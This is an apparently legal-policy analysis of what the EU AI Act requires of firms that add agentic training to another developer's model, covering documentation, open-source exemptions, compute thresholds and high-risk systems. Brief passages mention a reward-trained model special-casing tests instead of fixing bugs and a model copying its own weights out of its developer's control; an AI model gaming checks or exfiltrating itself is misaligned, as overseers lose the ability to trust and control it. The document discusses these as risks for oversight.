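Both annexes leave the format open. Most providers will probably use the Form, which combines the two sets of information and shows who may see each field. The Form is part of the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts led the drafting of that chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A signatory that modifies a model commits to documenting only the modification, in line with recital 109.

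The fields on the training process and the reasons for design choices have recommended lengths of 400 and 200 words, and only the AI Office and national authorities may see them. The AI Office receives the compute figure to two significant figures, national authorities receive only its order of magnitude, and system providers do not receive it. For the repair firm, a national authority would see 10^24 FLOP at best, which is too rough to compare with the one-third threshold.

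System providers see the Form's "Model dependencies" field, where a modifier names the model it started from. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi. A modifier that is a provider under the Act and uses the Form would have to give the original model's name to any company planning to build on its model, but not to the public.

The word "autonomous" appears once in the Form, among the examples of systems that a company might integrate a model into. In that field, the provider can list either suitable or unsuitable systems. A provider that lists unsuitable ones could complete the field by ruling out surveillance, without mentioning that it built the model to work autonomously. The field on intended uses offers the same choice.

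The Form also has a box, visible to system providers, for synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The box does not distinguish agentic training from ordinary fine-tuning, because a firm that generated its own rollouts and a firm that trained on emails written by a larger model should both tick it. Another field, visible only to the authorities, covers the models and methods that generated the synthetic data. For rollouts, an accurate answer would have to explain that the model produced the data by attempting tasks.

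The Form has no field for evaluation results. The code presents the Form as an easy way to compile what Article 53(1)(a) and (b) require, so a firm that completes every field can reasonably argue that it has done enough. It should still attach the results of its before-and-after tests, because the article mentions evaluation results and the code does not override the article.

Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place the model on the market. They must also update it for relevant changes and keep each earlier version until ten years after the model's release. A company that ships a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, has to judge which changes are relevant. Another day of the same training changes little in the documentation except the totals. A new kind of reward, a new tool or a much higher limit on turns is a relevant change, and the firm should record it when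 it happens, because nobody will be able to reconstruct it reliably five years later.

Signatories also publish contact details through which the AI Office and system providers can request information. If a system provider needs more than the Form contains to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory answers within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. A system provider worried about an agent's behaviour could therefore ask how the signatory trained it. The signatory might reply that a description of the behaviour is enough, and in many cases it would be right.

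### The two duties about data

The copyright policy must ensure that the firm finds and respects reservations of rights, by which rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data. For an agentic modification, this mainly concerns the source code, manuals and web pages that the firm copied to create its tasks. Article 53 requires the firm to have a policy but does not require the firm to publish it.

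The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* calls for a public summary that lists the main collections of training data and describes other sources in narrative form.

| Document | Who may see it | Would it reveal agentic training? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Yes, but the detail on environments and tools depends on the firm |
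| Information for system providers (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build on the model | Indirectly, through capabilities, connections to software and data |
| Model Documentation Form: training process and design choices | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Model Documentation Form: original model, intended uses, data origin | The same authorities and system providers | At most a hint |
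| Copyright policy | No duty to publish | No |
| Public training summary | Everyone | Not the method, though the data sources may suggest it |

The technical documentation stays confidential even after the AI Office has asked for it. According to the introduction to the Form, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's task. Officials who receive the documents must protect trade secrets under Article 78 of the Act. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information. A researcher, a journalist or a worker whose employer has bought the agent therefore has no right to see how the firm trained it.

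### A representative in the EU

A modifier outside the EU must also appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the EU before it places the model on the market. This duty comes from Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and paragraph 69 of the Guidelines expressly extends it to modifiers.

The representative verifies that the firm has drawn up the Annex XI documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for the authorities for ten years after the model's release, and answers reasoned requests from the AI Office. If it has reason to think the firm is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

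This gives a non-EU modifier's description of the training a private reader who has a legal reason to object if the description is missing. The representative can see that the field on the training process is empty, but would need technical help to see that "reinforcement learning on software tasks" leaves out three hours of unsupervised work. An EU-based modifier has no such reader.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, who founded a firm that represents model providers, takes the requests to show that the AI Office expects providers to have already drafted their documentation and appointed a representative.

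### When an open release removes these duties

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some openly released models from preparing technical documentation and information for system providers. Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. Neither exemption covers systemic-risk models. Section 4 of the European Commission's Guidelines sets out the conditions for these exemptions, which concern the licence, payment, and what the provider makes public.

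To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The disqualifying restrictions listed by the Commission include bans on commercial use or redistribution, limits on the number of users, and requirements to buy a separate licence for particular uses. The licence may still require users to credit the author or share modified versions on the same terms.

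The licence may also contain proportionate safety restrictions for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. For example, the repair firm could probably forbid people to run its agent unsupervised on the control systems of a power station. A firm can reasonably rely on paragraph 84 of the Guidelines, which deals specifically with safety terms, even though paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing terms.

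The original model's licence can also prevent a modifier from qualifying for the open-source exemption. If the licence requires every modified version to carry a limit on user numbers, the modifier's model does not qualify, no matter how much of it the modifier publishes.

The second condition is that the provider doesn't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission counts it as monetisation if companies have to pay for commercial use, or if the model is available only through a platform that charges or shows advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data also counts, unless the provider processes the data strictly for security. Optional paid services and transactions between microenterprises do not count.

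The repair firm could therefore publish its weights and still sell a hosted agent that runs on them. Its position would be weaker if the model worked only with the firm's own agent software, which it sold separately. The Commission treats paid services as monetisation when they are inseparable from the model and the model wouldn't work without them. Agentic training can create this dependence because the model learns a particular format for its tool calls. If the firm publishes that format, other developers can write their own software for it, and the model no longer depends on the firm's.

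Finally, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must include at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to integrate it. This list covers much of Annex XII, so an open release replaces most of the information for system providers with a public version. The published capabilities should include an agent's ability to work alone for hours.

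Under the exemption, the firm does not have to produce the technical documentation, which would cover the training method, the reasons for the design choices, the compute and the energy use, and no other document replaces it. The firm must still have a copyright policy and a public summary, but these are about data. If it publishes only what the exemption requires, no authority or user will have a document that describes how it trained the model to act.

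The exemption depends on how the provider releases its own model, even if the model it started from was open. A company that downloads an open model, trains it and sells access to the result without publishing the new parameters gets no exemption. Under paragraph 82, the Commission expects open licences to let recipients redistribute modified versions, even on closed, proprietary terms. Recipients who redistribute on those terms take on the documentation duties if their modification was large enough.

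The duties are less clear when a firm publishes a basic version of its repair model and sells a premium version with more agentic training, whose weights it keeps private. The basic version can keep its exemption under Article 53(2), because the Commission does not treat optional premium versions as monetisation. The firm should document the premium version separately. The Commission treats everything a provider does after pre-training as work on a single model, which might suggest that the premium version shares the exemption, but that can't be the intention, because the exemption depends on public parameters and the premium version has none.

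### What published weights reveal about training

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from recital 102. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They also "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights and the information on their architecture and usage are public. The first reason is a case for encouraging open releases, whatever they disclose. The second justifies lifting the documentation duties in particular, and it is much less convincing for agentic training.

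Anyone with the weights can run the model on long tasks, connect different tools, and measure how often it succeeds and how often it stops for user input. They can repeat these tests whenever they like, without having to trust the firm's description. For judging what a model can do, such testing is more useful than 400 words in a government file. Users of a closed agent can test it too, but only through the firm's product and only while the firm offers it.

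If the original model is also open, an outsider can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which parameters changed and by how much. That might show whether the firm trained all of the parameters or only some. But no known method can recover the tasks, the reward rule or the limit on turns from those billions of small differences. The outsider can't work out how much compute the firm used either, because a short run with large adjustments and a long run with small ones can end up equally far from the original.

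A model's behaviour also doesn't reliably show how it was trained. A model that reruns tests after every edit may have learned the habit through reinforcement learning or from another model's transcripts. The difference may matter to an official because a model trained on a reward can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by special-casing the tests instead of fixing the bug. An official who knows the reward knows where to look for such exploits, rather than having to guess from the weights alone which of countless situations to test.

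For example, outsiders know DeepSWE's reward rule and INTELLECT-3's limit on turns only because the developers published them, since neither could be learned from the downloaded files. Both teams published far more than the exemption requires, as developers of open models often do, but another firm could release equally capable weights with a one-page guide and still qualify for it.

The European Commission accepts part of this argument. In paragraph 75, it observes that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about "the data used for training or modifying a model", or about how the provider complied with copyright law. It gives this as the reason open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The same reasoning applies to the training method, which is no easier to recover from the weights than the data is. But the Act applies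 it only to data, so a modifier can't lose the exemption merely because its weights don't reveal the method. Only the legislature could change that, since the Commission's power to amend the annexes doesn't extend to Article 53(2).

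## When the modified model is a systemic-risk model

A firm loses the open-source exemption if its modified model is a systemic-risk model, however much it publishes. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on areas such as public health or security.

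The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that in spring 2025, when the Guidelines were still a draft, the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. By March 2026, Cursor had released Composer 2, whose total compute was about 2.3×10^25 FLOP on the rough estimate given earlier.

### Modifying a model that already has systemic risk

Under paragraph 70 of the Guidelines, if a firm changes a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the modified version, that version is also a systemic-risk model. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities because the original had them. For example, if the original took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, a firm that adds more than 10^25 FLOP meets the one-third criterion, so it becomes a provider and takes on the systemic-risk duties at the same time.

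This presumption depends on whether the original model is classified as systemic-risk, not on total compute. Suppose the Commission has designated a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP as systemic-risk. A firm that adds 2×10^24 FLOP becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, even though the total is below 10^25.

The original developer may also have persuaded the Commission that its model, trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, poses no systemic risk. Paragraph 70 would then not apply, but the Act's own presumption would, because the modified model would still be above 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would have to notify the Commission and make its own case that the modified version poses no systemic risk.

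### Adding enough compute to an ordinary model

A modifier can also start from an ordinary model and pass 10^25 once the original developer's compute is added to its own. Under paragraph 121, providers should count the compute behind any existing weights that they build into a model. One example given there is weight initialisation, which includes starting a training run from downloaded parameters.

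| Original (FLOP) | Added (FLOP) | Added ÷ original | Total (FLOP) | Above one third? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^24 | 5×10^24 | 0.83 | 1.1×10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 8×10^24 | 2.2×10^24 | 0.275 | 1.02×10^25 | No | Yes |

The firm that adds 5×10^24 FLOP is fairly clearly the provider of a modified model that the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities. The model's training used 1.1×10^25 FLOP in total, and the presumption applies even though neither company used 10^25 FLOP itself.

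The firm that adds 2.2×10^24 FLOP is much harder to classify. The Guidelines' section on systemic risk for modifiers covers only cases where the original model is already a systemic-risk model, so it doesn't apply to this firm.

On one reading of the text, nobody has any duties. The firm used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider. The original developer did not do the additional training, and its own model's training compute is still 8×10^24 FLOP. Cumulative compute determines how a model is classified, not who provides it. The drafting history supports this reading, because the April 2025 consultation document of the European Commission (2025) had a rule on cumulative compute and the final section on modifiers has none.

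Alternatively, passing 10^25 may itself be a significant change in systemic risk, which is enough under paragraph 62. The Act presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities, which it did not presume of the old one, and the one-third criterion is only indicative. On this view, the Commission may have dropped the draft rule because it thought paragraph 121 covered this case.

The problem with the second reading is that very little training can be enough to reach the threshold. If the original model used 9.9×10^24 FLOP, a modification using another 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the original compute, brings the total to 10^25. It is hard to call so small a run significant just because the original model was already near the threshold.

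The conflict arises only for a narrow range of original models. If C₀ is the compute used to train the original, a firm must use more than 10^25 − C₀ to pass the threshold and no more than C₀/3 to stay within the one-third criterion. It can do both only if C₀ is above 7.5×10^24. With any smaller original, a firm that brings the total above 10^25 has already used more than a third of C₀.

Passing 10^25 is probably best treated as evidence of a significant change, not proof of one. A firm that passes it with a light fine-tune and unchanged test results can reasonably say that it isn't a provider. That argument would be weak for a firm whose model can suddenly work unaided for hours, and such a firm should talk to the AI Office before release.

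Uncertainty about compute makes the second case worse. Suppose the firm used 1.2×10^24 FLOP for updates and 10^24 to generate rollouts. The total is 9.2×10^24 without the rollouts, but the cumulative definition includes them, which brings it to 1.02×10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. The original developer's published figure may leave out the compute used for its own rollouts. If the original compute is unknown, the fallback replaces only the one-third threshold and provides no figure for the sum. With the permitted error of 30%, an estimate of 1.02×10^25 is consistent with anything from about 7×10^24 to 1.3×10^25.

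### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. (Its contents are set out in paragraph 32, although paragraph 71 refers modifiers to paragraph 31.) The provider sends it through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents.

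Under the Guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the large pre-training run. A modifier may have no such run, so the natural equivalent is when it commits its GPUs to the agentic training. The firm that plans to add 5×10^24 FLOP knows at that point that it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks start before it has trained anything. A firm that ships small monthly updates might not find out until the ninth month, and only if it has kept a running total of its compute.

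In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that providers first notify when they have settled their compute budget, typically three to four weeks before training. Providers would then add detail after training and again when the model is final. Erben and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning an existing model requires a new notification. The Guidelines resolve this question for modifiers above one third, but not for the firm at 1.02×10^25.

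### Assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find out what it can be made to do, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The code of practice explains how to do this in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory writes a framework for managing the risks and confirms it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Before release, it identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. It sends the AI Office a Model Report on the measures and processes it used.

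These deadlines suit a company that finishes training a model before launching it. A firm that passes the 10^25 threshold through frequent updates already has its model on the market, so it can't confirm a framework two weeks before release. The chapter allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which may reduce the work but doesn't solve this timing problem.

The firm must also track and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. An incident counts even if the model caused it only indirectly. If the repair agent edits a hospital's booking software and the change leads to serious harm to patients, the firm must report it, even though its agent never dealt with a patient. The AI Office also counts serious security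 breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

The security duty covers the weights and the machines that hold them. If the original model is open-weight, anyone can already download it, so a thief gains only what the firm added. For an agent, that addition may well be both the valuable and the dangerous part of the model.

Because the open-source exemption no longer applies, the firm also has the ordinary documentation duties and must add the items that Annex XI requires only for systemic-risk models. It must therefore keep an official record of the agentic training, which is optional for an ordinary open release.

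### Why the duties extend to the whole model

The European Commission, following recital 109, limits the four ordinary duties to the modification. In paragraph 71, however, it says that the modifier must comply with the systemic-risk obligations, without stating a similar limit. It does not explain the difference.

A modifier could object that the recital makes no exception for systemic-risk models. It covers "the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models", and a systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model. On this argument, the modifier would have to assess only the risk that its own training added.

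But the recital's one example is technical documentation, which it describes as a way to comply with "value chain obligations". That fits Article 53 much better than Article 55. Article 55 has no such limit, and a recital can't add one. There is also a practical reason for the Commission's position. Suppose the original model has extensive knowledge of how to attack computer networks but can't stay on task for more than a few steps, and the firm's training lets it keep going for three hours. The danger comes from the combination, so a firm that tested only its own part would miss it. The firm might not even be able to define which part is its own.

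The firm's burden then depends on which model it modified. If the original was a systemic-risk model, its developer should have assessed it already. Under the code, signatories need not repeat earlier model assessments that are still appropriate, and the code encourages agreements to share information with downstream modifiers. The firm might be able to use the original results on, say, biological weapons, and concentrate on how the risks change when the model works unsupervised for long periods. It would need the developer's cooperation, which an open-weight licence doesn't guarantee.

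If the original was an ordinary model, its developer may have no systemic-risk assessment to share, because it never had to make one. The repair firm would then have to examine everything the original developer put into the model, including abilities the firm has no commercial interest in. Oddly, modifying the less powerful model can therefore be more work.

### Contesting the classification

With its notification, the firm can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The firm bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria as qualitative and says they give the Commission broad discretion.

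The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission treats this as a standard that rises as those models improve, and it also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The argument is decent for a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP that is based on an original from a couple of years ago. Erben and colleagues say that the threshold covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

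Agentic training may weaken that case. The Commission asks for benchmark results and strongly advises providers to include anything else relevant to capability, such as expected tool use and context length. The repair model might be mediocre at chemistry but close to the best models at three-hour software jobs. The Act does not say whether matching the best models in one area is enough. Another study in the same *Collection* proposes a single weighted score from benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Such a score could miss most of what the firm's training achieved, so the Commission should also ask for tests of long tasks.

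The firm can't contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model is harmless because safeguards block dangerous commands, although those safeguards do count towards mitigating the risks.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the firm sees a draft decision, has access to the file and can respond. If the Commission accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the firm, but a firm above the one-third threshold still has the ordinary duties. The firm must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might after more agentic training.

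### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 floating-point operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of outside experts whose responsibilities, according to the Commission, include warning the AI Office about systemic risks.

Besides autonomy and tool use, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include compute, data and the model's number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A successful coding agent could reach that number even if its model is far from the most capable. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that another Joint Research Centre study proposes the number of users as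 a key indicator of systemic risk.

The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If a provider passes 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then count instead from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

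Designation presupposes a provider, and the Guidelines do not cover designation when a modifier's training compute is below the one-third threshold. The Commission would first have to find that the modification was significant. Evidence strong enough for designation might also support that finding, if it shows that the risk came from the modifier's training rather than the original model.

### The review of the 10^25 figure

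In January 2025, France asked for an updated threshold by that August, when the duties would start to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany joined the request. According to Bertuzzi (2025), both countries wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the Commission was going to brief the member states on its plans in September.

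The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter gave a different reason in July 2025. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but by some estimates hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold, creating a faster way to contest it, or using criteria based on capabilities. In October, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year.

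An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on other systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The July 2026 amendment of the Act left the threshold at 10^25, as shown in Osborne Clarke's (2026) markup against the old text.

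The Commission can change it without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. Modifiers would therefore have some warning.

### What a higher figure would mean for modifiers

If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover either invented model or, on the rough estimate, Composer 2. The firm that added 5×10^24 FLOP would remain an ordinary provider. The firm that added 2.2×10^24 FLOP would have no duties under Chapter V unless the Commission found its modification significant for some other reason. The problem it faces now would instead arise with original models trained on between 7.5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

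An openly released modified model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP could also qualify for the open-source exemption, in which case its provider would no longer have to document how it trained the model to act as an agent.

If an original model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP were reclassified as an ordinary model, the Guidelines' one-third test would use the narrow definition of training compute, which probably excludes generating rollouts. A run like the repair firm's earlier one, which used 40% of the original's training compute counting all rollouts and 20% without them, could then fall below one-third even if the training did not change.

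The other effect would hurt the modifier. If it has to use the fallback threshold, its limit would fall a hundredfold, from 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^22 FLOP, once the original was no longer a systemic-risk model. A reform meant to relieve smaller companies would therefore tighten the limit for this one, unless the Commission changed paragraph 64 at the same time.

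## What the Act asks of a modifier below the threshold

A company that adds agentic training to someone else's model and stays below the one-third threshold normally doesn't have to tell anyone about the training, including the AI Office, the original developer, its customers and the public. The main exception is for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools. From December 2027, a company that sells one will have to describe the training in documentation for the authorities.

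The documentation duties in Article 53 and the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of general-purpose models. According to CMS, a company whose fine-tuning is modest and well below one third "remains solely an AI system provider", and the original developer keeps its duties for the model. But that developer has to document only its own work, so neither company has to document the added training.

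This assumes the change isn't significant in some other way, which a firm can't take for granted if a short training run produces a large jump in ability. CMS advises companies below the threshold to record why they are below it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which a firm treats any adaptation as a possible trigger and documents it voluntarily. That makes sense for agentic training, because the record would be the firm's best evidence if the Commission questioned its status.

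The firm is still a system provider, and the rules for systems have no compute threshold. Which rules apply depends on what the system is for and whether it interacts with people.

### Who is responsible for a high-risk system

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second is certain products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, and AI components that affect the safety of such products.

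A firm that trains a downloaded model and builds a high-risk system from it is the system's provider from the start, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. Article 25 covers firms that start from a finished system instead. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, such a firm becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
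- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. A firm that trained an existing recruitment system to work alone could therefore become its provider, even if the training used only 0.1% of the original model's compute.

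A company can change a system's purpose without training the model. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general chat system and uses a prompt template to make it filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the model is unchanged.

When another firm takes over as provider, the original system provider must give it technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The modifier seems to have no equivalent duty to the original provider, since Schnurr finds no direct requirement to tell the original provider about the change.

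### What Annex IV would reveal about the training

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation containing the items on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Point 2(a) covers pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and "how those were used, integrated or modified by the provider". A provider that trained an open-weight model would have to identify the model and explain how it used and changed it. Annex IV has no minimum, so the provider would have to include even a small training run.

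The firm must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for, which should include the reward. Where relevant, it must describe the training methods and data. It must also report the compute it used to develop, train, test and validate the system. That wording is broad enough to include the compute used to generate rollouts, so the firm couldn't leave it out by relying on the narrow definition of training compute.

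The firm must also assess what human oversight the system needs. The documentation for an ordinary general-purpose model does not include this assessment. It is particularly useful here because a firm that rewarded its model for finishing jobs without help has to explain how a recruiter can supervise the model and stop it when necessary.

A model that another company has already trained is the most obvious thing for point 2(a) to cover. The firm might argue that point 2(a) doesn't apply because a downloaded model isn't a pre-trained "system" or "tool", but that argument is weak.

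Point 2(a) doesn't clearly cover the training if one firm trains the model and another sells the high-risk system. For example, if a modifier sells its trained model to a software company that builds a recruitment tool with it, the software company is the provider but did not modify the model.

Article 25(4) partly fills this gap. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply. To write its own documentation, the software company needs to know the training methods, so the agreement should cover them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a modifier below the threshold to tell a customer about agentic training.

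Releasing the model under an open-source licence doesn't remove the duty, because the exception for open-source tools and components doesn't cover general-purpose models. But the duty is hard to apply to open-weight models. Thousands of firms may download one without contacting the developer, and a standard licence is unlikely to set out the help each of them needs.

The Annex IV documentation is for the authorities and is not public. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that small mid-caps, which are slightly larger than small and medium-sized companies, can now also use a simplified version.

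These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 25 and the duty to prepare technical documentation.

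Some systems may be exempt for longer. Mayer Brown explains that the rules apply to a high-risk system already in service before these dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that starts selling a recruitment agent in mid-2027 might therefore not have to document the training for years. Further agentic training after December 2027 could bring the agent under the rules, but the firm would first have to decide whether that training had changed the design significantly.

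### Agents that deal with people

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. It covers systems rather than models, and it too has no compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that retrains an existing generative system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

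The Commission expects more from agents, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the provider must design it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to the person instructing it at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

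Suppose an agent emails a supplier to renegotiate a delivery date. The supplier must be told that the sender is an AI agent and which company it represents, but need not be told which model it uses, how long it can work unsupervised, or how its developer trained it. The Commission considers a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" insufficient by itself.

A provider could challenge the requirement to disclose whom the agent acts for, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Still, the Commission has a good reason for the requirement: people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

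No notice is needed if it is obvious that someone is dealing with AI. The Commission's examples include code assistants available only to professional developers and internal assistants for properly trained staff. The software-repair firm may therefore not need to notify its own users. But if its agent replies to a member of the public who reported a bug, the agent must identify itself as AI.

Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. These marks identify the content as artificial and need not contain anything about the model's training.

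Consumer law could require a little more disclosure. A seller must disclose the essential characteristics of a service before a consumer is bound by a contract, and the Commission notes that AI functionality may be one of them. An agent's ability to spend money without asking might well qualify, but the training that produced this ability probably would not.

The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to modifiers of any size but do not require them to disclose their training. Since 2 December 2026, these prohibitions have included systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

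### Whether the original developer must foresee small modifications

In paragraph 65 of its 2025 Guidelines, the European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This might suggest that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and must deal with them.

That conclusion doesn't follow from paragraph 65 alone. DeepSWE's large gain from a tiny training run suggests that some small modifications may be as hard to foresee as large ones. The Commission was also explaining the duties of those who make large modifications, and did not say what original providers must do about small modifications.

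The Act's definition of systemic risk provides a better argument because it includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects. The Commission also expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. A developer that publishes its weights knows that other firms will fine-tune them, and by now it should expect some of them to add agentic training, even though it can't predict what a particular firm will do.

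The developer could object that another firm's version is not its model. In paragraph 23, on the lifecycle of a model, the Commission says that "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model" and refers to the section on modifiers. That section has no rule on the original provider's responsibility for small changes. The objection is a reasonable argument against having to assess every version that other firms make, but a much weaker argument for ignoring, before release, what others could easily turn the model into.

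A systemic-risk provider should therefore test more than the exact model it plans to release. It could do a modest amount of agentic training itself, then measure how much longer the model can work unaided and whether it has become better at tasks such as attacking computer networks. It could use the results to choose safeguards and decide whether to publish the weights. The Commission's Guidelines do not specifically require this test, but without it the provider might miss a change that a small team could make in a week.

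If other firms train the model through the provider's API, the provider keeps the weights and can stop serving a dangerous version. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can't count the copies, see what anyone does with them or take them back. It will then find out about a modification only if the modifier discloses it, someone else reports it, or something goes wrong.

Monitoring is difficult even when customers use a model through an API instead of downloading it. Schnurr says that a provider with many API customers may find it impossible to monitor every use of its system. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) concludes that original developers probably cannot predict or mitigate the risks from every modification. It adds that modifiers may know too little about the original model to identify the risks themselves. With an open-weight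 model, each side may therefore lack information that the other has. The provider has to do most of its risk assessment before release, while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

None of this applies to developers of ordinary general-purpose models, which on the rough estimates given earlier include Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.5-Air and Kimi K2.5. Unless the Commission designates one of these models, its developer has no duty under Chapter V to consider how agentic training might change it.

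### The same training in two products

Suppose a firm downloads the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 3.6×10^24 FLOP to train. The firm's agentic training, including all rollouts, uses 3.6×10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute. The model becomes somewhat more reliable at long office tasks, but its capabilities don't change dramatically.

The firm uses this model in two products. One is a general office agent that handles email, calendars and purchases. The other is a recruitment agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and produces a ranked shortlist.

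The firm's training compute is far below its limit of 1.2×10^24 FLOP, so it has no duties as a model provider for either product. It should still keep its estimate of the compute used to train the original model, because its own training slightly exceeds the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The original developer has no systemic-risk duties either.

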